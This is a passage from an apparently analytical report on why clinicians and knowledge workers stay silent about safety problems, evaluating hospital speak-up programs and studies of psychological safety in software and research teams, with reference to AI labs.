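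People cannot always explain why they held back. The Human Diver's *Authority gradient* quotes a simulation study in which researchers asked participants why they had not challenged the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. Thirty-seven percent had no answer, and only 12% mentioned the attending's authority. In 35% of situations, participants had noticed a conflict between what they knew and what the attending planned but decided not to raise it. Another 8% said that attendings broke standard procedures every day, so a violation may no longer have seemed worth mentioning. Rank may still have mattered despite the low figure for authority, because people can follow a rule such as "don't embarrass the boss" without being aware of it.

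Some clinicians may not know what to say. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, found that anesthesia residents taught specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than residents with only general teamwork training.

Simulations leave out much of what makes it risky to challenge a supervisor on a real ward. As Wong notes, the trainees in the transfusion experiment had never met the supervisor. A resident who will work with the same supervisor for years has more to lose from annoying her, but may also know that she welcomes questions. Participants in a simulation also have less reason to speak up, because no real patient is in danger. These differences could make silence either more or less common in simulations than in real operating rooms.

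Participants in the study that The Human Diver quotes said the simulation had not changed how they behaved, but people are poor judges of their own behaviour. Martin Bromiley writes in HindSight that nearly all clinicians who review his wife's case say they would have acted differently, yet most make the same mistakes in a similar simulation. Simulations can therefore correct the flattering answers people give in surveys, but they cannot show how often staff stay silent on a ward, because the experimenter decides how many errors occur and how obvious they are.

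### Harm, rank and self-doubt

Clinicians are more willing to speak up when they expect serious harm, but their discomfort about speaking also matters. In their survey of Swiss cancer staff, Schwappach and Gehring found that potential harm to the patient affected answers only slightly more than discomfort did. Discomfort also seemed to explain why staff without a managerial role were less willing to speak up than managers.

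Rank does not always have a clear effect on whether clinicians speak up. *Saudi radiology trainees’ insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace* (2025) reports how 81 trainees expected to react if a colleague accidentally broke sterile technique. About 67% said they would probably raise it with a nurse, 59% with an intern, 57% with a senior radiologist and 56% with a fellow resident. The trainees were about as willing to correct a senior radiologist as a fellow resident, although the paper presents these answers as a sign of hierarchy.

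Many clinicians who notice a problem wonder whether they are mistaken. The 18 surgical residents interviewed for *Young surgeons on speaking up* (2016) felt torn between leaving the final decision to the supervisor and protecting the patient. Their willingness to speak depended on the risk of harm, the strength of the evidence, their own knowledge and how approachable the supervisor was. *The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety*, a review of earlier research, found that junior doctors saw their inexperience as a barrier to challenging senior colleagues. Newly qualified nurses sometimes went along with unsafe practices for fear of "rocking the boat."

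Senior staff have similar doubts when a problem lies outside their specialty. Faculty and nurses told CRICO, which runs team training for operating rooms, that they feared being wrong and did not want to intrude on someone else's territory. An anesthesiologist may hesitate to comment on a surgical problem even though the surgeon is not her boss.

These doubts are often reasonable, but they are a poor reason to say nothing. Suppose a supervisor is right in nine out of ten disagreements with a resident. If the resident asks a short question each time, nine of the questions waste a few seconds and the tenth may prevent a serious injury. She has good reason to ask even if she thinks she is probably wrong, as long as the error would be much worse than the interruption.

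A clear standard makes it easier for clinicians to be confident that something is wrong. The National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up can be difficult not speaking up could be fatal* (2021) discusses the later death of a patient named Glenda during anesthesia. A monitor could have shown that her breathing tube was in the wrong place, because it traces each breath when the tube is in the lungs and shows a flat line when the tube is in the stomach. Britain's Royal College of Anaesthetists promotes the slogan "No Trace = Wrong Place" so that anyone in the room can raise the alarm. A nurse can point to a flat line without having to judge the anesthetist's skill. Displaying the airway guidelines in operating rooms, as Harmer suggested, would help in the same way.

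Other people's silence can add to the doubt. *Speaking up* (Srivastava, 2013) describes two doctors who realized after a patient's death that both had privately questioned whether he was fit for surgery. Neither had known about the other's worry, and each could take the other's silence as a sign that the operation was safe. This differs from the bystander effect described earlier, in which people stay quiet because they know that others have seen the problem.

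Some staff use a formal channel to avoid raising a concern in person. The nurses in *South Korean Nurses' Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety* relied mainly on the official reporting system and seldom spoke up directly. A report may protect future patients, but it usually comes too late to help a patient who is running out of oxygen.

### When the problem is a colleague's conduct

Martinez and colleagues, who developed the scales described earlier, found that trainee doctors were less willing to speak up about unprofessional behavior than about an ordinary safety threat. In *To err is human. To speak up?*, Murphy gives the example of a clinician who breaks the sterile field while placing a catheter as a safety threat, and one who pays little attention to new patients because of text messages as unprofessional behavior. Residents were much less likely to speak up about unprofessional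 behavior by an attending than by a nurse or another resident.

Anyone can break a sterile field by accident, and the remedy is obvious, but telling a doctor to stop texting suggests that he does not care enough about his patients. Presenting errors as a normal part of the job, as cockpit trainers came to do, works less well for rudeness or inattention, which are harder to describe as honest mistakes.

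Harassment may be even harder to confront. *Get Over It* describes a simulation at McGill University in which surgical residents saw a colleague being harassed. The 28 residents with usable data mostly responded passively, and many reassured the victim or delayed instead of confronting the harasser. The simulation was part of a clinical examination, so some residents may have kept quiet to protect their marks, while others may have intervened because they guessed the examiners wanted them to.

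## Do hospital-wide speak-up programs work?

Several health systems have tried to make it easier for all staff to speak up, including about a colleague's conduct. Their programs differ in what they change for someone who notices a problem.

| What the program changes | Examples | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | TeamSTEPPS; team training in US veterans' hospitals | She has words to use and a set time to use them |
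| A person to go to | England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians | She can avoid confronting her manager |
| Feedback to the colleague | Vanderbilt's reporting system; Ethos in Australia | Someone else delivers the message |
| Authority to stop work | Virginia Mason's patient safety alerts | She can act before she has persuaded anyone |

Most evaluations count reports or ask staff how confident they feel. Few check whether patients come to less harm.

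### Team training and surgical deaths

Two US government agencies based the TeamSTEPPS training program on the airlines' crew resource management. TeamSTEPPS reduces graded assertiveness to three sentences: "I am concerned," "I am uncomfortable" and "This is a safety issue."

Studies of TeamSTEPPS often rely on staff opinions of the program. *Enhancing Teamwork and Patient Safety Through TeamSTEPPS®*, a review of research on the program, describes operating room staff who felt more confident after training and intended to use its tools. The review also describes a change in behavior in a surgical unit, where staff from different professions had begun to meet daily within six months. *A human factors intervention in a hospital* evaluates the program in a Norwegian surgical ward, using staff surveys at the start and after 6 and 12 months. The researchers chose the ward partly because its leaders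 were willing to take part, so the results may not apply where leaders are reluctant.

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, provides much better evidence because it records surgical deaths. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills et al., 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had received team training with 34 that had not yet received it, using records of 182,409 operations from 2006 to 2008.

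Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anesthesiologists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge each other about safety risks and to use a checklist to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing afterwards. Over the next year, the trainers phoned each team four times to coach it and check its progress.

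Neily and colleagues counted deaths from any cause within 30 days of major surgery other than heart surgery, and adjusted the death rates for how sick the patients were.

| | Trained hospitals | Untrained hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 operations, before | 17 | 15 |
| Deaths per 1,000 operations, after | 14 | 14 |
| Change in deaths | −18% | −7% |
| 95% confidence interval for the change | −24% to −9% | −20% to +6% |

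Death rates fell more in the trained hospitals, but those hospitals had started with higher rates, and both groups ended at the same rate. The starting difference was small enough to be chance, and if some trained hospitals had just had a bad year, their rates would have fallen anyway. Neily and colleagues therefore also compared hospitals with similar starting death rates, size and complexity. In that comparison, the decline was about 1.5 times as large in the trained group (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.07), compared with about 2.5 times as large before matching. The matched result still favors training but suggests a smaller benefit than the 18% figure.

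Matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences. The VHA asked regional directors to rank possible training dates by how ready their hospitals were, so the order of training was not random. A hospital that is ready may have better managers or already be improving.

The same problem affects another of the study's main results, that deaths fell by a further 0.5 per 1,000 operations with each additional quarter of training. The hospitals with four quarters of training in a year had started earlier in the year than those with one, perhaps because they were readier, and that difference may account for some of the further fall in deaths.

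Even if the program saved lives, it may not have done so by getting people to speak up more. In the briefings, teams discovered that a patient was taking blood thinners or that they needed more equipment. A nurse can mention a missing implant during a briefing without interrupting or contradicting anyone, because the subject is already on the checklist. In the final interviews, 35 of the 74 hospitals reported better communication among operating room staff, while 49 reported greater efficiency. Neily and colleagues suspect that the briefings were a key part of the benefit. The researchers worked for the VHA center that ran the program, although the people who collected the data on deaths did not know what the study was testing.

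Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011), in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*, found that surgical complications also fell. They studied the same program, so this is not independent confirmation.

Studies elsewhere are less encouraging. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a systematic review, found only two other studies that measured deaths after team training. In the first, the death rate fell from 2.7% to 1% within nine months but was back up to 1.5% a year later. In the second, a randomized trial, deaths fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The trial's confidence interval runs from 62% lower odds of death with training to 72% higher, so it could easily have missed a benefit as large as the VHA's.

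### England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

Training does little for a nurse whose manager is the problem, or who has already spoken up and got nowhere. England's National Health Service (NHS) created a separate role for such cases after a scandal at Stafford Hospital, part of the Mid Staffordshire trust. In the late 2000s it emerged that the hospital had provided poor care and had high death rates. Many employees had known about the problems, but they were reluctant to speak up or were ignored by those in power (McCarthy, Dawson and Martin, 2020, *Openness in the NHS*). Robert Francis, who led two inquiries into the hospital, called in 2013 for greater openness across the NHS. He carried out a further review in 2015, after which every trust (a public body that manages one or more hospitals or other services) had to appoint a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian from October 2016.

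A guardian listens to a worker's concern in confidence, takes it to someone who can deal with it, and checks that the worker gets an answer. This could reduce what the worker expects to lose by speaking up and make a result more likely. However, the guardian usually can't fix the problem, so the result still depends on managers.

Staff use the guardians often. According to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026), guardians received 7,087 cases in 2017/18 and 38,158 in 2024/25. In the first half of 2025/26 they received 18,113, about the same as a year earlier. Only 17% of these involved patient safety or the quality of care, while 42% involved inappropriate attitudes or behavior and 39% the safety or wellbeing of workers. (One case can have several themes.) The program began with a scandal about patients, but it now largely serves staff who have problems with each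 other. Those problems can also affect patients, since a nurse who is afraid of a colleague is less likely to correct him.

Only 5,304 workers gave feedback. Of these, 74% said they would speak up again, but those who didn't give feedback may have been less satisfied. In 2.6% of cases, guardians recorded that a worker had suffered for speaking up. The true share could be higher, because harm such as a missed promotion may come long after the guardian has closed the case.

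The main independent evaluation, *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'* (Jones, Maben and colleagues, 2022), examined how trusts set up the role. The researchers interviewed 87 guardians and spent three months at each of six trusts. Some guardians worked full-time in the role, while others had no time set aside for it. One guardian decided to resign after having to stand outside in the rain to hear a worker's concern because the trust had provided no private room. Another said of colleagues' reactions to the role, "I've been labelled a troublemaker," which is what office workers told Milliken and colleagues they feared.

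Jones and colleagues could not determine whether guardians make workers more willing to speak, because the role varied too much to compare trusts fairly. They also reviewed 34 papers on efforts to get people in health care to speak up and found the evidence piecemeal. Researchers had often overlooked how workplace hierarchies can keep even a well-designed communication course from working.

In surveys of NHS staff, McCarthy and colleagues found that ratings of how fairly and effectively their trust handled reports of errors rose from 3.36 out of 5 in 2007 to 3.73 in 2017. The ratings rose by about 0.02 points a year before the 2013 inquiry report and 0.06 a year afterwards. Little of this rise can be due to the guardians, because most trusts had them for only about the last year of that period. The government had also introduced other measures, including a legal duty to tell patients when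 something goes wrong. The inquiry itself may have contributed, but every trust heard about it at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

More recently, the National Guardian's Office reports that the staff survey's score for speaking up fell from 6.45 to 6.37 in 2025, its lowest level in five years. In that survey, 71.1% of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5% trusted their organization to address them. At least 15% of staff therefore felt safe raising these concerns but did not trust their organization to act. For concerns of any kind, the figures were 61.5% and 47.6%. The guardians seem better placed to reduce the fear of speaking up than the belief that it is futile, since a worker can see that her name stayed confidential even if her manager did nothing.

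In July 2025, a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended abolishing the National Guardian's Office, which had trained and supported the guardians and published the figures. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out what happened to the Office's work when the Office closed on June 30, 2026. NHS England, which oversees the service, took over the training, support and data collection. Trusts became responsible for publishing their guardians' contact details and for providing them with psychological support from 2027. The national register and the Office's reviews of speaking up in particular organizations or groups ended. The guardians remain because the standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires them, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain part of NHS Standard* (2025).

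During the consultation, some people worried that guardians would hesitate to seek advice from NHS England because it is also a regulator. NHS England promised to keep the advice separate from its regulatory work. The change also makes the program harder to evaluate. Employers rather than guardians now submit the figures, and the national count leaves out primary care and independent providers for 2026/27, so a drop in the total may not mean fewer people are speaking up.

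### Telling a colleague about a complaint

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee has a system for problems that are too minor for a disciplinary hearing but too awkward for many people to raise face to face. Staff report a colleague's unprofessional behavior, and a trained peer tells the colleague about it privately. If the reports continue, a senior leader draws up a plan for the colleague, with punishment as a last resort.

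*Evaluation of a culture change program to reduce unprofessional behaviours* (Westbrook, Urwin and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the evidence from American hospitals. In one study, 71% of people who received a message after being reported had no further reports in the next year. This doesn't show that the message works, because reports are rare for most people. If reports about a doctor arrive at random, on average once every three years, the chance of none in a given year is about 72% even without a message. To show an effect, researchers would need to compare people who received the message with similar people who did not.

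Another study, of 202 surgeons and 13,653 patients, found more complications among patients whose surgeons had more reports from coworkers. People may be less likely to warn a rude surgeon, though careless surgeons might also attract more reports. Either way, the reports seem to be useful information about safety.

St Vincent's Health Australia extended the idea in 2017 with a program called Ethos. All staff, including cleaners and administrators, can send messages of praise as well as criticism. Ethos also trains staff to speak up on the spot, and the messages are meant for when they feel unable to do so. Across eight hospitals, staff sent about 14 messages per 100 employees, according to *Hospital staff reports of coworker positive and unprofessional behaviours across eight hospitals*.

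Westbrook and colleagues surveyed staff at five of the hospitals in 2018 and again about three years later. The share who experienced rudeness or bullying at least weekly fell from 41.7% to 35.5%. The share who had experienced extreme behavior, such as assault or unwanted touching, in the past year fell from 14.6% to 10.0%. Staff also rated their own skill at speaking up higher in the second survey.

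The improvement was uneven. The table shows the change in the odds of more frequent rudeness or bullying, adjusted for differences in who answered.

| Group | Change in odds | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | −24% | Yes |
| Non-clinical services, such as cleaning | −59% | Yes |
| Managers and administrators | −34% | Yes |
| Allied health and clinical services | −14% | No |
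| Nurses | −11% | No |
| Doctors | −2% | No |

The result for doctors is uncertain because only 75 answered the second survey, but more than 600 nurses did, so a large improvement among nurses is unlikely. Three of the five hospitals also had no significant change individually, although the odds fell in all of them. The program's effect was least clear among nurses and doctors, whose speaking up would matter most for patients because they are the most likely to notice a clinical error.

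The study had no comparison hospitals, and the pandemic came between the two surveys. Some administrators may have met less rudeness because they were working from home. The response rate also fell from 31% to 17%. If 150 of the nearly 7,000 people who didn't answer the second survey had answered and reported frequent rudeness, the share reporting it would have been back at almost 42%. Westbrook and colleagues found no sign that people's reasons for answering had changed, but so many answers are missing that the decline is suggestive at best. Among staff who knew about Ethos, 30% thought it effective, 26% did not, and 37% were unsure.

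### When the colleague is powerful

A private message may not be enough to change the behavior of someone who thinks the hospital cannot do without him. Dixon-Woods, Campbell and colleagues (2018) studied this problem at Johns Hopkins Medicine, a large American health system, in *Improving Employee Voice About Transgressive or Disruptive Behavior*. After discovering serious misconduct by a physician, Johns Hopkins had commissioned researchers from a British university to interview 67 leaders and frontline staff in confidence.

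The interviewees described "untouchables," usually senior physicians who broke rules or bullied people without consequence because they held power or brought in money. One leader described a nurse who told a surgeon to put on an isolation gown, and he refused. She had spoken up, so more assertiveness training would not have helped her. Other staff had stopped raising concerns because nothing happened when they did, and even senior leaders were afraid of being seen as disloyal.

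Johns Hopkins presented these findings at open meetings, which prompted several people to report colleagues. One said they wanted to see whether leaders were serious. The health system also trained its leaders, coordinated its many reporting channels, and expanded an office called Safe at Hopkins that works outside the normal hierarchy. Over two years the office handled 382 reports and did 55 in-depth reviews. Most of the people reported were referred for support such as coaching, and nine eventually lost their positions of power.

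Those nine cases are better evidence of change than the 382 reports because they show that the organization acted against people staff had thought were safe. Colleagues could see that a physician's role had changed even though the decision was confidential, and one manager said such action had restored their faith in the leadership. But nobody formally evaluated the program, and its founder co-wrote the paper. It is unknown whether staff in general became more willing to speak up or whether patients became safer.

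### Authority to stop work

In 2002, Virginia Mason, a medical center in Seattle, adapted a practice from Toyota, whose workers can halt the assembly line when they notice a defect. Any staff member who sees a situation likely to harm a patient must issue a patient safety alert and stop whatever could cause further harm. A senior manager then has to look into it.

The system addresses a weakness of the other programs, which is that the person with the concern still has to convince somebody while the danger continues. It resembles a rule that would have let the Air Florida first officer abandon the takeoff himself. Like the two-challenge rule, the duty to report gives a junior nurse some protection. But she may still suffer for it later if the surgeon resents the interruption, and she has to recognize the danger first. Managers must also tolerate false alarms.

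The alerts are a plausible remedy, but the evidence for them comes mainly from Virginia Mason's own experience. The medical center redesigned much of its other work on Toyota's principles during the same years, so even a clear fall in harm would not show how much the alerts contributed.

### What a rise in reports means

Hospitals often cite rising numbers of reports as a sign of success. The number depends on three things:

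reports = problems × share that staff notice × share of those that they report

Suppose a hospital receives 100 reports one year and 150 the next. In the first year, it had 1,000 problems, and staff noticed half of them and reported a fifth of those. The second year could look like any of these:

| What changed | Problems | Share noticed | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care got worse | 1,500 | 50% | 20% | 150 |
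| Staff became more willing to report | 1,000 | 50% | 30% | 150 |
| Staff became better at spotting problems | 1,000 | 75% | 20% | 150 |
| Care improved and staff became more willing | 750 | 50% | 40% | 150 |

Every row has the same total, although the hospital is much more dangerous in the first row than in the last. A low total is just as ambiguous. In *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness*, an interviewee from an English hospital trust thought the trust was probably doing better than others but admitted that "you don't know what you don't know" if staff are reluctant to come forward.

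The number of cases reported to a guardian is also hard to interpret. Some guardians told Jones and colleagues that they avoided publicizing their role because they had no time for more cases, so their organizations would have few cases for reasons unrelated to safety or trust. The number could also fall because speaking up has become easier, since staff have less need of a guardian when managers listen better.

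A hospital can narrow the possibilities by comparing reports with a measure that does not depend on staff's willingness to report, as Edmondson's drug study did with chart reviews. If the charts show a steady rate of errors while reports rise, staff have probably become more open. The mix of reports also helps, because deaths and serious injuries are hard to hide. Growing trust should mostly add reports of minor errors and near misses, while worsening care should also add reports of serious harm.

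Deaths avoid this ambiguity but, like fatal plane crashes, are too rare to judge a single organization by. The average trained hospital in the VHA study had about 850 operations a year in the database, or about 14 deaths at the starting rate. An 18% fall would prevent two or three of them, but chance commonly moves such a number by about four in either direction. One hospital therefore has to rely on chart reviews, staged errors and interviews, but a large health system can use deaths. It usually cannot train all its hospitals at once, so it could choose at random which go first and compare their death rates with those of the hospitals still waiting.

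## What is known about software, research and other knowledge-work teams?

Software engineers and researchers are closer to the staff of an AI lab than pilots and surgical teams are, in two respects. They more often work on problems without a known solution, and they may not learn for months that a decision was wrong. Pilots and surgical teams mostly follow established procedures, and their mistakes can kill someone within minutes. The best-known study of software and research teams took place at Google, which owns one of today's frontier labs.

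### Google's Project Aristotle

In the mid-2010s, Google's researchers ran a project called Aristotle to find out what makes a team effective. According to Google's *Understand team effectiveness* (2015), they studied 115 engineering teams and 65 sales teams. The teams had three to 50 members, with a median of nine.

The researchers used four measures of team effectiveness: ratings by executives, by the team's leader and by its members, and sales compared with a quarterly quota. They had also considered counting lines of code written or bugs fixed, but more code isn't necessarily better, and a team that fixes many bugs may have created many of them. Executives cared most about results such as product launches, while members cared most about the team's culture. Sales quotas don't apply to engineers, so the researchers had only subjective ratings for engineering teams.

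To explain the differences between teams, the researchers interviewed leaders and used more than 250 survey items, including one on whether people felt safe expressing divergent opinions. They ran over 35 statistical models and looked for factors that predicted several measures of effectiveness in different kinds of team. Google lists five, in order of importance:

1. Psychological safety
2. Dependability, which means that members finish good work on time
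3. Clear roles, plans and goals
4. Work that matters personally to the members
5. A belief that the work makes a difference

How members worked together mattered more than who they were. Seniority, team size, workload and members' individual performance had no significant association with effectiveness.

Google's account includes no effect sizes, tables or data, so outsiders cannot tell whether psychological safety came first by a wide or trivial margin. The omission is serious because Google tested many variables. If researchers test 250 unrelated survey items at the usual 5% threshold, about a dozen will look significant by chance. Google's researchers reduced this risk by requiring consistent results across measures and types of team, but outsiders cannot check how well that worked.

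Google also reports that executives rated teams with a stronger culture as effective twice as often as other teams. That could mean 80% against 40%, or 10% against 5%. Executives' praise could also strengthen a team's culture, since people whose team is praised have less reason to fear admitting a mistake. Project Aristotle is therefore weak evidence about how much psychological safety matters, although its main conclusion agrees with published research.

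### Peer-reviewed studies of software teams

Lenberg and Feldt (2018), in *Psychological Safety and Norm Clarity in Software Engineering Teams*, noted that Google's results were known only through press reports and that few researchers had studied psychological safety in software teams. They surveyed 217 people in 38 teams at five Swedish organizations, measuring psychological safety with Edmondson's seven items. They also asked whether the team's norms were clear, meaning that members knew and agreed on how they should behave. Respondents rated their own team's performance and their own job satisfaction.

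The table shows how much each outcome rises, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same.

| Predictor | Team performance | Job satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Clear norms | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Together, psychological safety and clear norms accounted for 23% of the variation in performance and 30% of the variation in satisfaction. Lenberg and Feldt concluded that clear norms matter more than safety, but their data are too imprecise to show that. Based on the standard errors they report, the gap of 0.07 for performance has an estimated standard error of about 0.11, and the gap of 0.17 for satisfaction has one of about 0.13, so either gap could be due to chance. They also treated the 217 people's responses as independent, although teammates share a leader and a workload, so the true uncertainty is probably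 larger.

Clear norms could make it easier to give a warning. If a team has agreed that anyone who sees a failed test should delay the release, an engineer who does so is following a rule, not attacking a colleague. But the survey did not cover what the norms were, so a team whose members all know never to question the deadline would also score high on clarity.

Other researchers have studied what makes software teams feel safe. Alami, Zahedi and Krancher (2023) combined interviews with a survey of agile teams, which work in short cycles and adjust their plans often, in *Antecedents of Psychological Safety in Agile Software Development Teams*. According to a summary by Santana and colleagues, safety was higher where teams made decisions collectively and where the organization's leaders took responsibility for safety. *Psychological Safety in Agile Software Development Teams*, by Buvik and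 Tkalich, reports a survey of 236 members of 43 Norwegian teams, which found that autonomy increased safety. Both results suggest that engineers feel safer when they have a say in their work, though feeling safe may also lead people to seek more of a say.

Google, by contrast, found no association between consensus-driven decisions and effectiveness. Both findings can be true, because sharing decisions could make people more comfortable without improving what the team produces.

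Low safety may also lead engineers to take their questions outside the team. Lenberg and Feldt describe a 2017 survey of 1,345 software engineers in which those who felt safe tended to consult teammates, while those who felt unsafe tended to use outside sources. An engineer may solve her problem this way without her teammates learning that she had it.

Nearly all this research is weakened by collecting all its data from the same respondents. Santana and colleagues found no exceptions among their 28 studies, such as a study that asked members about safety and managers about performance. When the same person answers both sets of questions, the association can look stronger than it is, as Edmondson's 1999 results suggested.

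Three of the 28 studies also adapted Edmondson's items to software work, for instance by asking about openness to technical suggestions rather than about personal vulnerability. This makes the questions more relevant to programmers but shifts them toward promotive voice and away from admitting errors or giving warnings.

The literature has grown quickly, but these problems remain. Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams*, mapped 112 studies published up to June 2026. Of these, 67 had evidence about productivity and 25 about software quality. Few followed teams over time or could separate cause from effect. The 112 also include studies of human factors in general, so fewer are about psychological safety itself.

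### Why the type of work matters

Psychological safety should help a team more when its members have something to learn from each other. Workers who pack boxes by a fixed method can do well without much discussion, but researchers trying to explain a strange experimental result have no fixed method to follow, and the cause may be a mistake that one of them is embarrassed to mention.

Bret Sanner and Stuart Bunderson tested this idea in a meta-analysis of 51 studies covering 17,944 people in 3,687 teams. They identified three features of knowledge-intensive work: complexity, a need for creativity, and a need for sensemaking (working out what an ambiguous situation means). Two research assistants matched the jobs in the workplace studies to government databases that rate occupations on such features. Sanner and Bunderson then compared studies of occupations above and below the median on each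 feature.

Psych Safety's summary, *When Feeling Safe Isn't Enough*, gives the correlations below, adjusted for imprecise measurement. Each range covers the three features.

| Correlation between psychological safety and | Above the median | Below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Team learning | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| Team performance | 0.36 to 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.27 |

Based on the squared correlations, safety accounts for about 42% of the variation in learning in the more demanding occupations and 13% in the others. The difference is larger than chance would easily explain for all three features. When Sanner and Bunderson divided the studies by sensemaking, the confidence intervals for performance overlapped, so that comparison is less certain.

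Of the earlier field studies of safety and learning, 81% involved occupations above the median in creativity, and 78% involved occupations above the median in complexity. Sanner and Bunderson therefore expect the usual average correlations to be too high for the workforce as a whole. This bias matters less for research teams, because their work resembles the jobs studied. AI research would probably rank high on all three features, so the higher correlations are the better guide.

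These findings still do not show that making a research team psychologically safer would improve its work. The occupational databases describe a typical job, not what a particular team was doing, and the regressions rested on only 27 studies for learning and 22 for performance. The data also fit another explanation, in which demanding work drives learning and safety only strengthens that effect. If so, a comfortable team with easy tasks would learn little. "Learning" in this research also includes asking for feedback and trying new methods, and a team can do plenty of both without anyone questioning whether the project is dangerous.

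### Drug development

Drug development is the closest studied parallel to high-stakes industrial research. Its teams work to deadlines, make products that can injure the people who use them, and bring together specialists who may not understand each other's evidence. *Exploring the Relationship between Team Diversity, Psychological Safety and Team Performance* (Bresman and Edmondson, 2022) studied 62 such teams at six large pharmaceutical firms.

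In INSEAD Knowledge's *Psychological Safety Unlocks the Potential of Diverse Teams*, researchers describe their own study of team diversity and performance. They combined differences in gender, age, tenure and expertise into one diversity score, and measured psychological safety with an established survey. Senior leaders rated each team's performance without knowing either score, which avoids the single-respondent problem in the software studies. The researchers report that more diverse teams performed slightly worse on average, and that the disadvantage was larger where safety was below average. Where safety was high, more diverse teams performed better, and their members were also more satisfied with each other.

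A plausible explanation is that specialists help a team only if they speak up. A toxicologist who sees a worrying liver result may hesitate to raise it when everyone else in the room is discussing the trial schedule. In a team of toxicologists, someone else would probably notice it too.

The study doesn't test that explanation directly. The combined score doesn't show whether expertise, age or something else produced the pattern, and expertise is the part most relevant to spotting a danger. Sixty-two teams is also a small sample for showing that the association between two factors depends on a third. INSEAD Knowledge gives no effect sizes. The outcome was again performance as rated by senior leaders, who might give a low rating to a team that halted a promising drug, even if halting it was right.

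### Blameless reviews after failures

Many software companies hold a blameless review after a serious failure, such as an outage. Suppose an engineer deletes a customer database because the live system looks the same on her screen as the test system. The team reconstructs what she could see at each step and why the command seemed reasonable, whereas in an ordinary inquiry her manager might ask who typed it. The team then looks for changes that would help prevent the same mistake, such as giving the live system a red background or requiring a second engineer to confirm a deletion. It writes down the sequence of events and the planned fixes so that others can learn from them.

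The engineer knows more than anyone about what happened, so the team needs her to be frank. A promise not to punish her makes it safer to tell the truth, and once the problems are fixed, her colleagues see that speaking up gets results.

The software research offers some indirect support. Manzoor and colleagues list eight studies that associate a supportive, no-blame climate with sharing ideas and reporting mistakes. But a company can hold blameless reviews and still have a climate of blame if managers count an engineer's mistakes against them when deciding on promotions. Santana and colleagues cite research linking psychological safety to a set of agile practices that includes retrospectives, which are regular meetings to discuss how a team's recent work went. They also cite evidence that safety affects how people take part in daily team meetings. Such meetings may therefore work best in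 teams that are already fairly open.

A blameless review is also limited because it starts only after something has gone wrong. Teams can review near misses too, but somebody has to mention them first.

### Code review

In code review, one or more colleagues read a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the shared code. They write comments, the author revises the change, and in many teams it cannot go ahead until a reviewer approves it. This makes criticism routine, so a junior engineer who finds a fault in a senior colleague's work is doing her job as a reviewer, much as error-focused cockpit training made it part of a first officer's job to catch the captain's mistakes. If approval is required, she can also stop the change without persuading a manager.

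Social pressures still affect code review, however. Alami and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement in Code Review*, identified three values that guide engineers when they review each other's work: accountability to the team, a wish to learn, and a commitment to peer harmony. A reviewer whose sense of accountability prompts her to object to bad code may soften or drop the objection to preserve harmony. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of research on the practice, lists superficial approvals as a persistent problem. Engineers often write these approvals as "LGTM," for "looks good to me."

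Review can also make mistakes riskier. Santana and colleagues point out that comments are often public and remain in the project's history, so an author's error may stay visible for years. This can make people who already feel unsafe defensive or lead them to censor themselves.

Language models are changing both sides of code review. When a model reviews the code, its neutral tone can spare the author some stress, but Alami and colleagues found that engineers then felt answerable to their own standards and no longer to their peers. When a model writes the code, criticism should be easier because there is no author to offend. However, eye-tracking research cited in the *Roadmap* indicates that people look less closely at AI-generated code, perhaps because they trust it too much. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) adds that reviewers can learn a colleague's strengths and weaknesses, whereas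 a model's competence is uneven and hard to predict. It also warns that the interpersonal benefits of review may be lost. If engineers spend less time criticizing each other's work, they may get less practice at hearing and giving bad news.

### Few studies count warnings

Most of this research measures performance, learning or satisfaction, and few studies measure whether anyone warned of harm. For example, Lenberg and Feldt's performance questions included whether the team delivers on schedule and within budget. An engineer who delays a release because she has found a danger could lower her team's score on both.

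Manzoor and colleagues group the performance outcomes in the 112 studies they reviewed under productivity, quality, innovation and satisfaction. Silence appears in those studies mainly as an obstacle to psychological safety. They found much less research on team decision-making than on communication and collaboration, although a warning usually helps only if it changes a decision.

A few recent studies look more directly at speaking up. Bessah and Deneckère (2026) used a survey and interviews to study speak-up climate in agile teams, and found that it was associated with what people expected of supportive leaders and with obstacles in the organization. They measured the climate as people perceived it, so the study does not show how many warnings anyone gave.

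*Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) uses 116 quotes from two online forums for software engineers and project managers. Santana and colleagues had sorted the quotes by type of interpersonal risk. Fifty expressed concerns and 35 disagreed with an idea, but only five drew attention to errors and three admitted mistakes. These numbers don't measure how often people speak up at work, because people choose what to post on a forum and may be telling strangers something they never told their team. A "concern" can also be about a deadline or a difficult colleague.

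Code review leaves a written record, which lets researchers study behavior more directly. *Psychological Safety Framework in Pull-based Open Source Projects* (2025) notes that most earlier research relied on interviews and surveys in companies. In open-source projects, the code and often the discussion around it are public, so researchers can see who challenged whom and what happened next. The record does not include objections that people kept to themselves. But researchers could confidentially ask reviewers who approved changes that later caused serious failures whether they had noticed anything wrong at the time.

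## How strong is the evidence, and can psychological safety do harm?

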